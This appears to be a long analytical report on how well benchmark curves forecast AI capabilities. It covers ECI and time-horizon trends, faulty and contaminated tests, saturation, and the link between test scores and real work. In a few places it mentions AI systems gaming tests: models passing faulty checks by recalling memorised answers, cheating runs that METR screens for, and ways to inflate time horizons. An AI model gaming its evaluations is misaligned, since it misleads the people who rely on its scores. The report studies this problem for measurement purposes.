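| Cotra, January 2026 | ECI record of 154, rising 15.5 points a year, trend-informed judgement | ECI of 169 at end of 2026 | 174 by November | 5 points too low | At least seven weeks too late |

Cotra's two January forecasts implied that a system with an ECI of 169 would have a time horizon of about 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra had that ECI, and its horizon was about 40 hours. METR's change of tasks may explain part of the gap, but the gap also fits other evidence that software skills have improved faster than the average of all tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so both suit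 reinforcement learning well. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and might have missed one.

It is risky to estimate time horizons from ECI scores, as some forecasters have done for models that METR hasn't measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that horizons inferred from the ECI at 80% reliability are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own internal work.

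The linear trend in the ECI may be out of date. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report from early November, which estimated that Anthropic's models had gained on the ECI about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval for the overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution to research. The highest score by any company's model rose less sharply, gaining 20 points in the year after Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025, about 1.3 times the pace Cotra had extrapolated. A company can gain faster than this record by catching up with its rivals, and a Google model held the record when the year began. A forecaster could defend a slope for 2027 of anywhere from 15 to 30 points a year, and would have to judge how much of the past year's pace came from a single company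 and how much would last.

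## Saturated and contaminated tests

Epoch AI and METR built their scales because individual tests become less useful over time. A test saturates when systems reach the highest score its questions allow, which flattens the benchmark curve. A test is contaminated when its questions or answers get into a system's training data, which raises the curve.

### How faulty questions lower the ceiling

The highest reachable score on a test is usually below 100% because some questions are faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Ong and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Some questions were unclear, some had no correct option or several, and some had the wrong option marked as correct. In virology, 57% were faulty, including one whose marked answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. The researchers estimated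 an error rate of 6.49% for the whole test, after adjusting for the size of each subject.

A system that knew every subject perfectly would therefore score about 93.5% on MMLU, and perhaps a point more if it sometimes guessed the answer marked correct on a faulty question. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and that AI companies have stopped publishing their MMLU results.

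The faults in SWE-bench Verified are mostly in the programs that check the repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a check that demands details the problem never mentions. One program looks for a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails.

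That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the test's 500, whereas Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of only 5–10%. The o3 model consistently solved 362 of the 500, so those at least are solvable. A system that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84%. Models have together solved more than that, 87%, in Epoch AI's runs. A model can pass a faulty check by recalling or guessing what the check requires, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

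Newer and harder tests have higher rates of faulty problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the test's 350 problems and removed 12 after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. An automated review with a human check judged 27.4% of the test's 731 public tasks broken, and a panel of engineers judged 34.1% broken.

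Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six physics tests. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists examined the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Removing the faulty ones cut the set from 202 questions to 116 and raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. The corrected score is probably a little too high, because any faulty question that the model passed by luck stayed in. On CMT-Benchmark, a 50-question test of condensed-matter theory, the physicists repaired 29 questions and dropped one. The score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and most of that rise did not come from dropping questions the model had failed.

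| Test | Faulty questions | Ceiling for a system that passes only sound questions | Leading score before any correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.5% | 93.5% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 16% | At most 84% | 80.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 27–34% | 66–73% | 80.3% |
| Physics in Humanity's Last Exam | 43% | 57% | 47.3% |
| FrontierMath, first version | 42% | 58% | 40.7% at the end of 2025 |

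The record in the SWE-Bench Pro row is above the calculated ceiling, so an error rate does not translate directly into a ceiling. Some of the benchmark's faults help models, because weak checks let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named weak checks as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. Even if all of those tasks counted as passable, the ceiling would be about 75%, still below the record, so models must also be passing some tasks whose checks are unfair to them. The calculated ceilings are rough guides to where honest scores should start to flatten.

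### What a hidden ceiling does to a forecast

Assuming a ceiling of 100% makes forecasts too high on a test with many errors, and the one-attempt scores of successive Claude Sonnet models on SWE-bench Verified, from June 2024 to May 2025, give an idea of how much. Extending them to the end of 2025 gives these forecasts:

| Curve | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Error (best score 80.9%) |
|---|---|---|
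| Straight line | About 98% | 17 points too high |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 88–89% | 8 points too high |
| Logistic, ceiling 84% | 80–81% | Less than 1 point too low |

The middle forecast nearly matches the AI Digest respondents' 88%, so an unnoticed ceiling could account for their whole error. This is a backtest that uses OpenAI's count of faulty problems, which nobody had in May 2025. The close match in the last row is also partly luck, because the winning score may include some faulty problems that the system passed. But the calculation suggests that knowing the ceiling would have improved a seven-month forecast by about eight points, which is more than most of the differences between forecasting methods in earlier sections.

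The timing error can be much larger. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 90% in March 2026, but if the ceiling is 84%, a system can only reach 90% by passing faulty problems, so that date has little to do with how fast AI improves.

Saturation also causes the opposite mistake of reading a flattening curve as a slowdown in AI. The leading OpenAI scores on MMLU that Lee lists were 86.4% in 2023, 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. The gains shrank from 2.3 points to 1.5, and extending that trend would suggest that progress was nearly over. But against a ceiling of 93.5%, the models' remaining errors on sound questions fell from 7.1 points to 4.8 and then 3.3, or by about a third each time. Progress was slower than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, when these errors halved roughly every year, but it was far from stalling.

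The physics tests were more misleading, because their scores were low enough to look like a real weakness. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, the published score for GPT-5.6-Sol was 32.3%. Because the official answer key is secret, Ansari and colleagues wrote their own, and they measured 82.6% on 56 of the 70 problems before repairing any of them, so most of the difference came from the marking. On another test, PHYBench, the marking program gave no credit for an answer algebraically equivalent to the one in the key. A forecaster extending the published scores would have put expert-level physics years away when systems were already close to solving the well-posed problems.

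Faulty questions may also explain part of Claude Fable 5.2's shortfall on Humanity's Last Exam as a whole. Its score of 74.2% is well above the physics ceiling of about 57%, so the other subjects must have a smaller share of faulty questions than physics.

A forecaster can look for a test's ceiling before scores reach it by checking the questions that every current system fails. There are fewer of these as scores rise. OpenAI's reviewers had to read only about a quarter of SWE-bench Verified.

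### How often curves go flat

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers results for 3,765 benchmarks in image recognition and language. Of the 1,079 frontier curves with at least five records over at least a year, 460 rose steadily, 378 rose and then went flat, and 241 stayed flat for a long time and then jumped.

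A flat curve has not necessarily reached a ceiling. Of the 619 curves with a long flat stretch, 241, or about four in ten, later turned upwards, and a curve's shape alone isn't enough to tell which ones will. Ott and colleagues point out that a curve can flatten because a test has reached its limit, because methods have stopped improving, or because researchers have lost interest. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more different dates, so loss of interest is common.

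Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied 60 language benchmarks that companies and researchers still use in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). They call a benchmark saturated when its top five systems score near its ceiling and too close together to tell apart. By their index, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated. The share was 42.9% for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old, but this difference could be due to chance. The four benchmarks with secret test questions were about as saturated as the 56 public ones, though four are too few to show whether secrecy helps.

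The index measures only how close the best systems' scores are to each other, and it uses the highest score so far as the ceiling, so it can rate a test as saturated when every system does badly. It also treats some large gaps as ties. On a test of 500 questions, leading scores of 81% and 74% would get a "high" rating, although chance would rarely produce a gap that large. When the researchers changed the setting responsible for this, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their ranking hardly changed. Concluding that half of all benchmarks are saturated would therefore overstate the result.

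Larger tests were less saturated. Small differences between good systems remain visible for longer on a test with more questions, so a forecaster gets more usable points before the curve flattens.

### Joining an old test to its successor

A forecaster who switches to a harder test has two short curves instead of one long one. Lee points out that people know Humanity's Last Exam is harder than MMLU but have no obvious way to say how much harder. To join the curves, the forecaster needs systems evaluated on both tests and a rule for converting scores between them.

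Costa tested two such links in August 2026. The rule is a straight line,

new score = α + β × old score

with both scores on some chosen scale, such as logits. If the slope β is 1, the new test is harder or easier by the same amount for every system, and a forecaster can shift the old curve by α and carry on. If β is larger than 1, a given improvement looks bigger on the new test, and no shift will line the curves up.

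Costa compared METR's old and new versions of the time horizon across seven systems, measuring both in doublings, and found a slope of 1.206. One doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. This fits METR's own figures. Its doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days on the old version, and dividing that by 1.206 gives 90 days, compared with the 89 days METR found on the new version. A forecaster who extended the old trend for a year would predict 3.3 doublings. If METR measured the outcome on the new version, it would report about 4.0, and the forecast would be too low by a factor of 1.6 even if AI had improved exactly as predicted.

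A curve that mixes the two versions is no safer. Suppose both versions agree at one hour. A model that scored 15 minutes on the old version would score 11 minutes on the new one, and a model that scored four hours would score 5.3 hours. If the second model came out a year after the first, the doubling time is 91 days on the old version and 76 days on the new. A chart that uses the old score for the first model and the new score for the second gives 83 days, which matches neither version.

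The slope's 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, which would put the error after a year between 5% and a factor of 2.5. Costa's method also treats the old scores as exact, but noise in them usually makes a fitted slope too small, so the true slope may be higher.

The relationship between MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores, which is based on six systems, depends on the choice of scale. The next table applies Costa's slopes on four scales to a hypothetical system that scored 80% on MMLU and 50% on MMLU-Pro, with a successor that scores 90% on MMLU.

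| Scale | Slope | Forecast for MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Plain percentages | 1.312 | 63% |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 | 63% |
| Probit (like the logit, but based on the normal curve) | 1.043 | 68% |
| Logit | 0.976 | 69% |

A forecaster who assumed the gap between the tests would stay at 30 points would forecast 60%. The interval for the logit slope is 0.79 to 1.16, which gives forecasts of 66% to 72%. Costa estimates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 23 common systems for this link and 31 for METR's.

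The link between an old test and its replacement also fails when forecasters need it, because once the best systems all score near 93% on MMLU, their MMLU scores no longer differ, though their MMLU-Pro scores still can. The systems common to both tests must therefore include weaker ones that score well below the old test's ceiling, and somebody has to run them on the new test. METR could not do this for its three oldest models. Epoch AI reran older models after it upgraded the software it uses for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Scores rose significantly although the problems were unchanged, so Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* by default shows only results from the new version, including those of the rerun models.

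A new test can also inherit the old one's faults. Researchers often build tests from earlier ones because paying people to write and label questions is expensive. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced wrong labels that had passed unchanged from source datasets into newer benchmarks. A new test may also not stay useful for long. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of the test. A forecaster who wanted a three-year curve for software repair would have to join results from at least three tests, and each join would add error.

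Costa also found that the whole record relies on very few sources. Of 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon work, so a fault in that collection of tasks would affect most of the evidence. Only seven systems had both a published estimate of training compute and a time horizon, so there is little data for checking a compute-based curve.

### How answers reach the training data

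AI developers train language models on text and code from the internet, where many tests are also published. They can filter out copies of a test, but the answers often exist elsewhere. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 public software projects. The original fixes are in the projects' code, which AI developers use for training, and the release notes describing them are also public. On one problem, the checks required an option called edit_only, which the problem didn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that the software had gained this option around version 4.1, and its solution passed.

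Exam questions can also end up in training data. MMLU's questions came from textbooks, practice exams and free websites, and several of the physics tests reuse published exercises. Testers have to send even new, private questions to the company whose model they are testing. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) sent companies their unpublished questions, assuming the companies would not train on them.

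A system can also fit a test without seeing any of its answers. If researchers try hundreds of settings and keep the ones that score best on the test, the final score partly reflects how well those settings happen to suit its particular questions. This effect builds up over years of published research on the same test.

*LeakScale* (2026) points out that a test question may appear in the training data without changing how the model answers it, while a small hint may change the answer and leave no matching text to find. To measure the effect on scores, the study generates fresh tasks, controls which of them a model sees in training, and compares the results. Nobody outside the leading companies can do this with commercial models, so researchers have relied on rebuilt tests.

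### How much contamination adds

The usual way to check for contamination is to write new questions in the style of the old ones and see how far scores fall. Recht and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image tests that researchers had used for almost a decade. They collected new photographs from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11–14 points on ImageNet and 3–15 points on CIFAR-10.

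The researchers thought overfitting to the old tests was unlikely to be the cause. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the gain was 1.69 points. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images, and they nearly recovered the original scores by choosing only the easiest of their new photographs.

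That argument depends partly on the scale, as Costa's did. On the logit scale, the best and worst CIFAR-10 models they list give a slope of about 0.9, so later models gained slightly less on the new test than on the old one. This is consistent with some overfitting, but far too little to explain drops of this size.

Zhang and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems to match the difficulty of GSM8k, a popular set of grade-school math word problems. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People given 15 minutes solved slightly more new problems than old ones, and two models from before GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both sets. If a later model did much worse on the new problems, the cause was therefore probably its training.

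The most affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems, and some families, such as Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models, did worse at almost every size. Models that assigned the old questions a higher probability, a sign that they had seen them, tended to show bigger drops. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. The researchers suspected that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen some of the answers. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

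OpenAI's 2026 evidence of contamination concerns frontier models, which are the ones forecasts follow. OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench Verified problem over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem in some cases. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given hints, so OpenAI used a second model to check for them. The transcripts show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

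The 31 nearly impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6 points of its score, which gives a rough estimate of how much memory contributed. The true figure could be lower, because some solutions may have been lucky guesses, or higher, because memory may also have helped on sound problems. In the six months before OpenAI's post, the best score on the test had also risen by 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI concluded that gains on the test now mostly reflect exposure to its problems during training, and in February 2026 it stopped reporting scores and asked other developers to do the same.

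The same gain could also be read as fast progress. With a ceiling of 84%, a rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would mean that systems had solved about two thirds of the sound problems still left. The published scores can't distinguish between the two readings, which is reason enough to stop extending the curve.

Grade-school problems and software repairs may differ because memorization helps more with the repairs. A strong model can solve a word problem it hasn't seen, but it can't work out the name of a function that only the hidden checks mention, so memorization helps most on the faulty problems that set the ceiling. Gema and colleagues saw something similar on MMLU, where some models did at least as well on the faulty questions in law and formal logic as on the sound ones. A score above a test's calculated ceiling is therefore a warning sign of contamination.

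Whether contamination makes a forecast too high or too low depends on what is being forecast and when the contamination occurs. Suppose a test's yearly scores are 40%, 50% and 60%, of which contamination contributed 0, 3 and 6 points. Extending the published scores in a straight line for two years gives 80%. Without contamination, the scores would have been 40%, 47% and 54%, which extend to 68%. If contamination keeps growing at the same pace, 80% will be right for the published score but 12 points too high for a clean test of the same skill, twice the error in the latest score. If developers start filtering their data, the published score will also fall short of 80%. If contamination begins only after the forecaster has drawn the curve, the forecast will be too low for the published score.

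*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes checking whether scores on a test rise after its release by more than scores on other tests would predict. This check needs no new questions and can at least flag a curve that needs a closer look.

### Whether stable rankings rescue a forecast

Defenders of old tests reply that contamination and faulty questions change the scores but usually leave the order of the systems alone. The evidence is fairly good. Recht and colleagues found that the order of models was almost the same on their new images. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that ImageNet supports conclusions about which model is better much more securely than conclusions about error rates in general. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores on the corrected FrontierMath were higher across the board, but rankings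 were similar. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) calibrated its method on deliberately contaminated models, then measured contamination in 47 public ones. Most of the score inflation was common to all 47.

There are exceptions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models (those that have had only the main training run) could reproduce whole questions and answers across a set of 20 benchmarks. Giving those questions no credit lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking. Gema and colleagues also report large changes. For example, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 moved from 16th to first in virology once they removed the faulty questions. But that model had been only three points behind the leader on about 100 questions, so its old rank meant little.

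A forecast of when systems will reach a given accuracy can be wrong even if a new test ranks them in exactly the same order. In Recht and colleagues' ImageNet study, models kept nearly the same order on a new set of images, but the best system of 2018 fell from 96% to 90% on the five-guess measure, about what the winner of the 2013 contest had scored on the original images. A forecast of the year in which systems would label ordinary photographs 96% correctly would have been at least five years too early on the new images, and no one could have detected the error from the ranking.

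Inflating every system's score equally would do less harm, since it would raise the whole curve without changing its slope. But the finding about the 47 models compares systems with each other, whereas a benchmark curve compares systems released years apart. A test can't be in the training data of a model trained before the test came out, but it may appear many times in the training data of a model trained three years later. Contamination that grows with release date makes the slope too steep without changing the ranking, because later systems would score higher anyway.

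A stable ranking helps with narrower forecasts, such as which company will lead at the end of the year. It also helps link a test to its successor, because if both put the systems tested on them in the same order, they probably measure something similar. But forecasters still need to run old and new systems on the same fresh questions to estimate how far apart the systems are on the new test, and therefore how fast the curve should rise.

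## What a score stands for and which tasks are chosen

A forecaster can correctly predict a benchmark score for a given month and still leave readers with a wrong idea of what AI will be able to do. Someone who asks for a forecast of SWE-bench Verified usually wants to know how well AI will repair software, and the score measures that only to the extent that the test's tasks and marking resemble the real job. METR proposed the time horizon because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores "remains unclear", but the time horizon has much the same problem.

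### The same score with less ability behind it

In testing, a "construct" is the ability a test is meant to measure. Construct drift is a change over time in how much of that ability a given score reflects. Leaked answers can cause it, and so can training on tasks that resemble the test's.

Suppose a model trained for general use scores 60% on a coding test and can do half of the repairs that a software company gives it. Two years later, a cheaper model also scores 60%, after long practice on problems like those in the test, but can do only 30% of the company's repairs. A forecaster who predicted that cheap models would reach 60% by then was right about both the score and the date, but the company had planned on the cheaper model doing half its repairs.

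A company could lengthen its model's time horizon by collecting machine-learning and cybersecurity problems and training on them, because few tasks determine the horizon at the long end. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from the time when Claude Opus 4.5 was new, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models. Suppose those 14 tasks alone set a model's horizon, and the model solved seven. With METR's formula and β at 0.86, solving one more would lengthen the horizon by 40%, and solving two more would double it, which takes more than six months on the long-run trend. METR's actual fit uses all the tasks, so the real effect is smaller.

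METR keeps its tasks private and has reviewers look for runs in which a system cheated to get its score. Companies can still train on similar tasks, which isn't necessarily improper, since a model that practises cybersecurity gets better at cybersecurity. But it makes forecasting harder, because the curve combines general gains with gains limited to the kinds of task in the test, and the proportions may change from year to year.

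### Passing the tests and doing the work

A model can pass a test without doing the job well, even if it has had no special practice. Most agent tests use automatic scoring, which can check whether code runs correctly but not whether anyone would want to maintain it. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and succeeded substantially less often when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

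METR has also studied how success on SWE-bench Verified carries over to real projects, work that its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) listed as forthcoming. Maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, rejected about half of the code changes that had passed the benchmark's checks. At that rate, the record score of 80.9% at the end of 2025 would mean acceptable repairs for about 40% of the problems.

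If maintainers always rejected half of the repairs that pass the test, a forecaster could halve the curve. Scores of 40%, 60% and 80% would become 20%, 30% and 40%, and a straight line that reached 100% on the test a year later would reach 50% in usable repairs. But the rejected share may change, so a correction measured on one generation of models may be wrong for the next. The share could grow if companies train models to satisfy automatic checks, or shrink if they train them to write code that people like to read.

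The rate at which maintainers reject successful work also can't be converted into a fixed reduction in the time horizon. If they rejected half of that work at every task length, no system would succeed more than half the time at any length, and there would be no 50% horizon. They probably reject less of the short work, in which case the horizon shrinks by an amount that depends on how quickly rejections rise with task length.

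In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI could automate its own organisation. Its researchers gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from their work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded "not yet". By then the leading models had passed, or were close to, the ECI score that Cotra had forecast for the end of the year. The forecast was therefore roughly right or too low, but the models still could not do the work that such a score might have suggested they could.

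A score can also understate ability. In February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra notes that the results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of the horizon would suggest. These jobs came with unusually exact specifications, and programmers can test a compiler against thousands of existing programs. How well a horizon predicts success on a particular job therefore seems to depend heavily on how easily an agent can check its progress.

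### Whether AI capability has a scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the trouble goes deeper than faulty tests. Gregory Lewis, who wrote the essay as a contractor for the research group Forethought, holds that nobody has a scale of AI capability with equal units, so a claim such as "progress is speeding up" has no definite meaning. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To say how fast AI is improving, or that one advance was bigger than another, people need a scale on which every unit stands for the same amount of ability.
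2. A measurement supplies such a scale only if it tracks ability almost exactly. A much looser link is enough to show which of two systems is better.
3. No existing measurement of AI tracks ability that closely.
4. Existing measurements can therefore rank AI systems but can't show how far apart they are, or whether the gaps are growing.

Lewis's example of a good scale is temperature, because a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming wherever it starts. By contrast, a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths exam is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but nobody would call the first pupil 50% better. Such comparisons work only when the score is very closely tied to the ability it measures. A person who takes twice as long as a sprinter to run 100 metres is about half as fast, because time and speed are nearly the same thing. Good footballers also tend to run faster than bad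 ones, but a player who ran twice as fast would not be twice as good.

Most of the essay argues that every AI measure falls short in this way. Elo ratings come closest to avoiding the problem, because a rating gap fixes the odds of winning, and being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at chess. In other areas, the odds of winning don't show how much better one model is. If one model beats another on coding problems 99.9% of the time, its odds are about a thousand to one, but it isn't a thousand times better at programming.

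The ECI's units depend on the assumed shape of the curve that links ability to score. On Epoch AI's S-curve, going from 27% to 50% on a test is a gain of one unit of ability, and going from 50% to 88% is a gain of two. On a straight line, the second gain is only about 1.7 times the first. It is unclear from the data which shape is right. Lewis points out that Epoch AI also tried a straight line cut off at both ends, and that the two shapes explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. Lewis considers this particular problem fairly minor, because a different shape would change the details of the chart but not its overall pattern.

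The time horizon has a true zero, and one horizon can be twice another. But Lewis shows that METR's horizons closely follow the share of tasks a model solves, with the horizon doubling for about every six percentage points gained. This may be because the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so a steady rise in score produces an exponential rise in horizon. It would be odd to treat the horizon itself as the scale of ability, because the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would then be bigger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

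Lewis also reports that if one edits the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its estimated 50% horizon falls by about a quarter, even though the model would be more reliable. METR's method fits one S-curve to all the tasks, and better results on short tasks make that curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

The most consequential part of the essay for forecasters concerns 2024, when both the ECI and the time horizon began to rise faster. People often treat the two as independent evidence of a speed-up. Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could have produced both:

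- Benchmarks published from 2024 onwards lean towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and on average they separate strong from weak models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. On a sharper test, the same gain in ability produces a bigger gain in score.
- METR's collection joins a set of very short software actions, which make up the easiest quarter, to a set of longer tasks. Progress speeds up at about the point where models finish the first set and start on the second.

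Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that did not change over the period and separates models less sharply. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because a real speed-up would fit the same data.

Epoch AI interprets the data differently. On three of its four measures, two straight lines fit best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the rest. If new tests alone had caused the change, one might expect all models to improve faster once companies began using those tests. Lewis could answer that models without reasoning rarely scored high enough to reach the sharper tests. Running old and new models on one unchanged set of tasks, spread evenly over a wide range of difficulty, would help separate the two explanations.

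Lewis thinks it helps only a little to reply that time is a sensible unit because employers pay for labour by the hour. On this view, doubling the horizon roughly doubles useful work, whatever it means for intelligence. While the horizon rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of programmers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up. Lewis prefers economic figures, such as what people will pay for a better model, partly because readers already know why they matter.

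The argument weakens forecasts of dates less than it weakens statements about speed. If a forecaster predicts that a model with certain test results will appear in July, the predicted date stays the same whether the vertical axis shows ECI points, hours, or any other measure that ranks models in the same order. Nobody can tell whether Cotra's miss of 16 hours on the time horizon was worse than her miss of 5 points on the ECI, but measured in time, both forecasts were at least six weeks too late.

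The choice of scale still affects the extrapolation, because a trend that is straight on one scale bends on another. A forecaster can choose between scales by checking which one gave better predictions in the past, without deciding which one shows true ability. Many forecasts end by claiming that AI will automate some kind of work once it reaches a certain level, such as a one-month time horizon. A better scale doesn't help with this step, because the link between the level and automation is a judgement that data about the curve can't test.

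### Tasks that get into tests

Test designers need tasks that they can describe completely, give to someone new to the project, and score easily. METR says its tasks are self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both people and AI, and it compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. Most paid work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a system, and there is often no automatic test for the results.

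Benchmark designers also favour tasks at the edge of what AI can do. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledges that, like most test makers, it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. This makes benchmark curves steep. Suppose a profession has 100 kinds of task. AI can already do 40, another 20 look feasible within two years, and 40 look out of reach. A test made from the 20 that look feasible would go from 0% to 100% in two years, or 50 points a year, while the share of all 100 that AI can do would rise from 40% to 60%, or 10 points a year.

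The field that the tasks come from matters at least as much. In July 2025 METR applied its method to nine existing benchmarks in other fields and found similar exponential trends, but time horizons of very different lengths. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had poor vision. The note also gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. If the trends run in parallel, a gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings, or about three years at the long-run rate. The trends may not be parallel, though, since METR found different doubling times even for two sets of software tasks.

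For some collections of tasks, length doesn't predict success. SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance programming jobs with known prices. OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly follow the hours it takes, had no relation to whether a model could do it. METR's note doesn't explain why. A time horizon fitted to such tasks would be meaningless, because the method assumes that longer tasks are harder.

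The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Accounts of the first task differ. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. On either account, the models had improved within a year but were still much weaker on these tasks than on tasks that a program can mark.

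Verdicts like "clearly below" and "borderline above" are hard to extrapolate because there is no defined distance between them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks graded this way to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters who want a long series of numbers will therefore end up using checkable tasks. These tasks also suit reinforcement learning, so the curves most often extended probably come from the fields where AI improves fastest.

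### Results that get onto the curve

A frontier curve shows the best published score, so a company that hides its poor results doesn't change the record on any single test, but it does affect an index that combines tests, such as the ECI. Lewis counts about 200 models and 50 benchmarks in the ECI, with most models tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks. If the missing scores tend to be the bad ones, the index will rate those models too highly.

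Public benchmark curves can understate progress when developers withhold good results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its conclusions, but outsiders can't check them or plot the redacted data.

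Gaps can also arise from lack of time. In mid-2026 METR listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it asks readers not to treat its chart as a complete record. It says it publishes every estimate it can stand behind for a public model, so these gaps probably don't depend on whether a model did well.

Keeping only the record scores can also steepen the curve, because a record is partly luck. Suppose five companies each have a model that would solve 70% of an endless supply of similar questions. On a test of 100 questions, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the best of the five will on average score about 75%. If the number of such models grew to ten, the best would average about 77%, although no model had improved. The effect is about half as large on a test of 500 questions, and it steepens the curve only if the number of competing models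 grows.

Time horizons are noisier than that. The record doubled every 166 days between Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, and 20 November 2026, when it reached 40 hours. Measured from Opus 4.5, at 4.9 hours, it doubled every 119 days. The difference could mean that the 12-hour measurement was too high by chance, but METR's change of tasks in November could also explain it. Forecasters can reduce this problem by fitting the trend to all the strong models of each period instead of starting from the latest record.

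### Horizons inside AI companies

In late 2026 OpenAI and Google published data on how often AI agents succeed at tasks given to them by the companies' own staff. The first instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in September. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have taken, and it left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The second instalment followed on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help. Success also depended on the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

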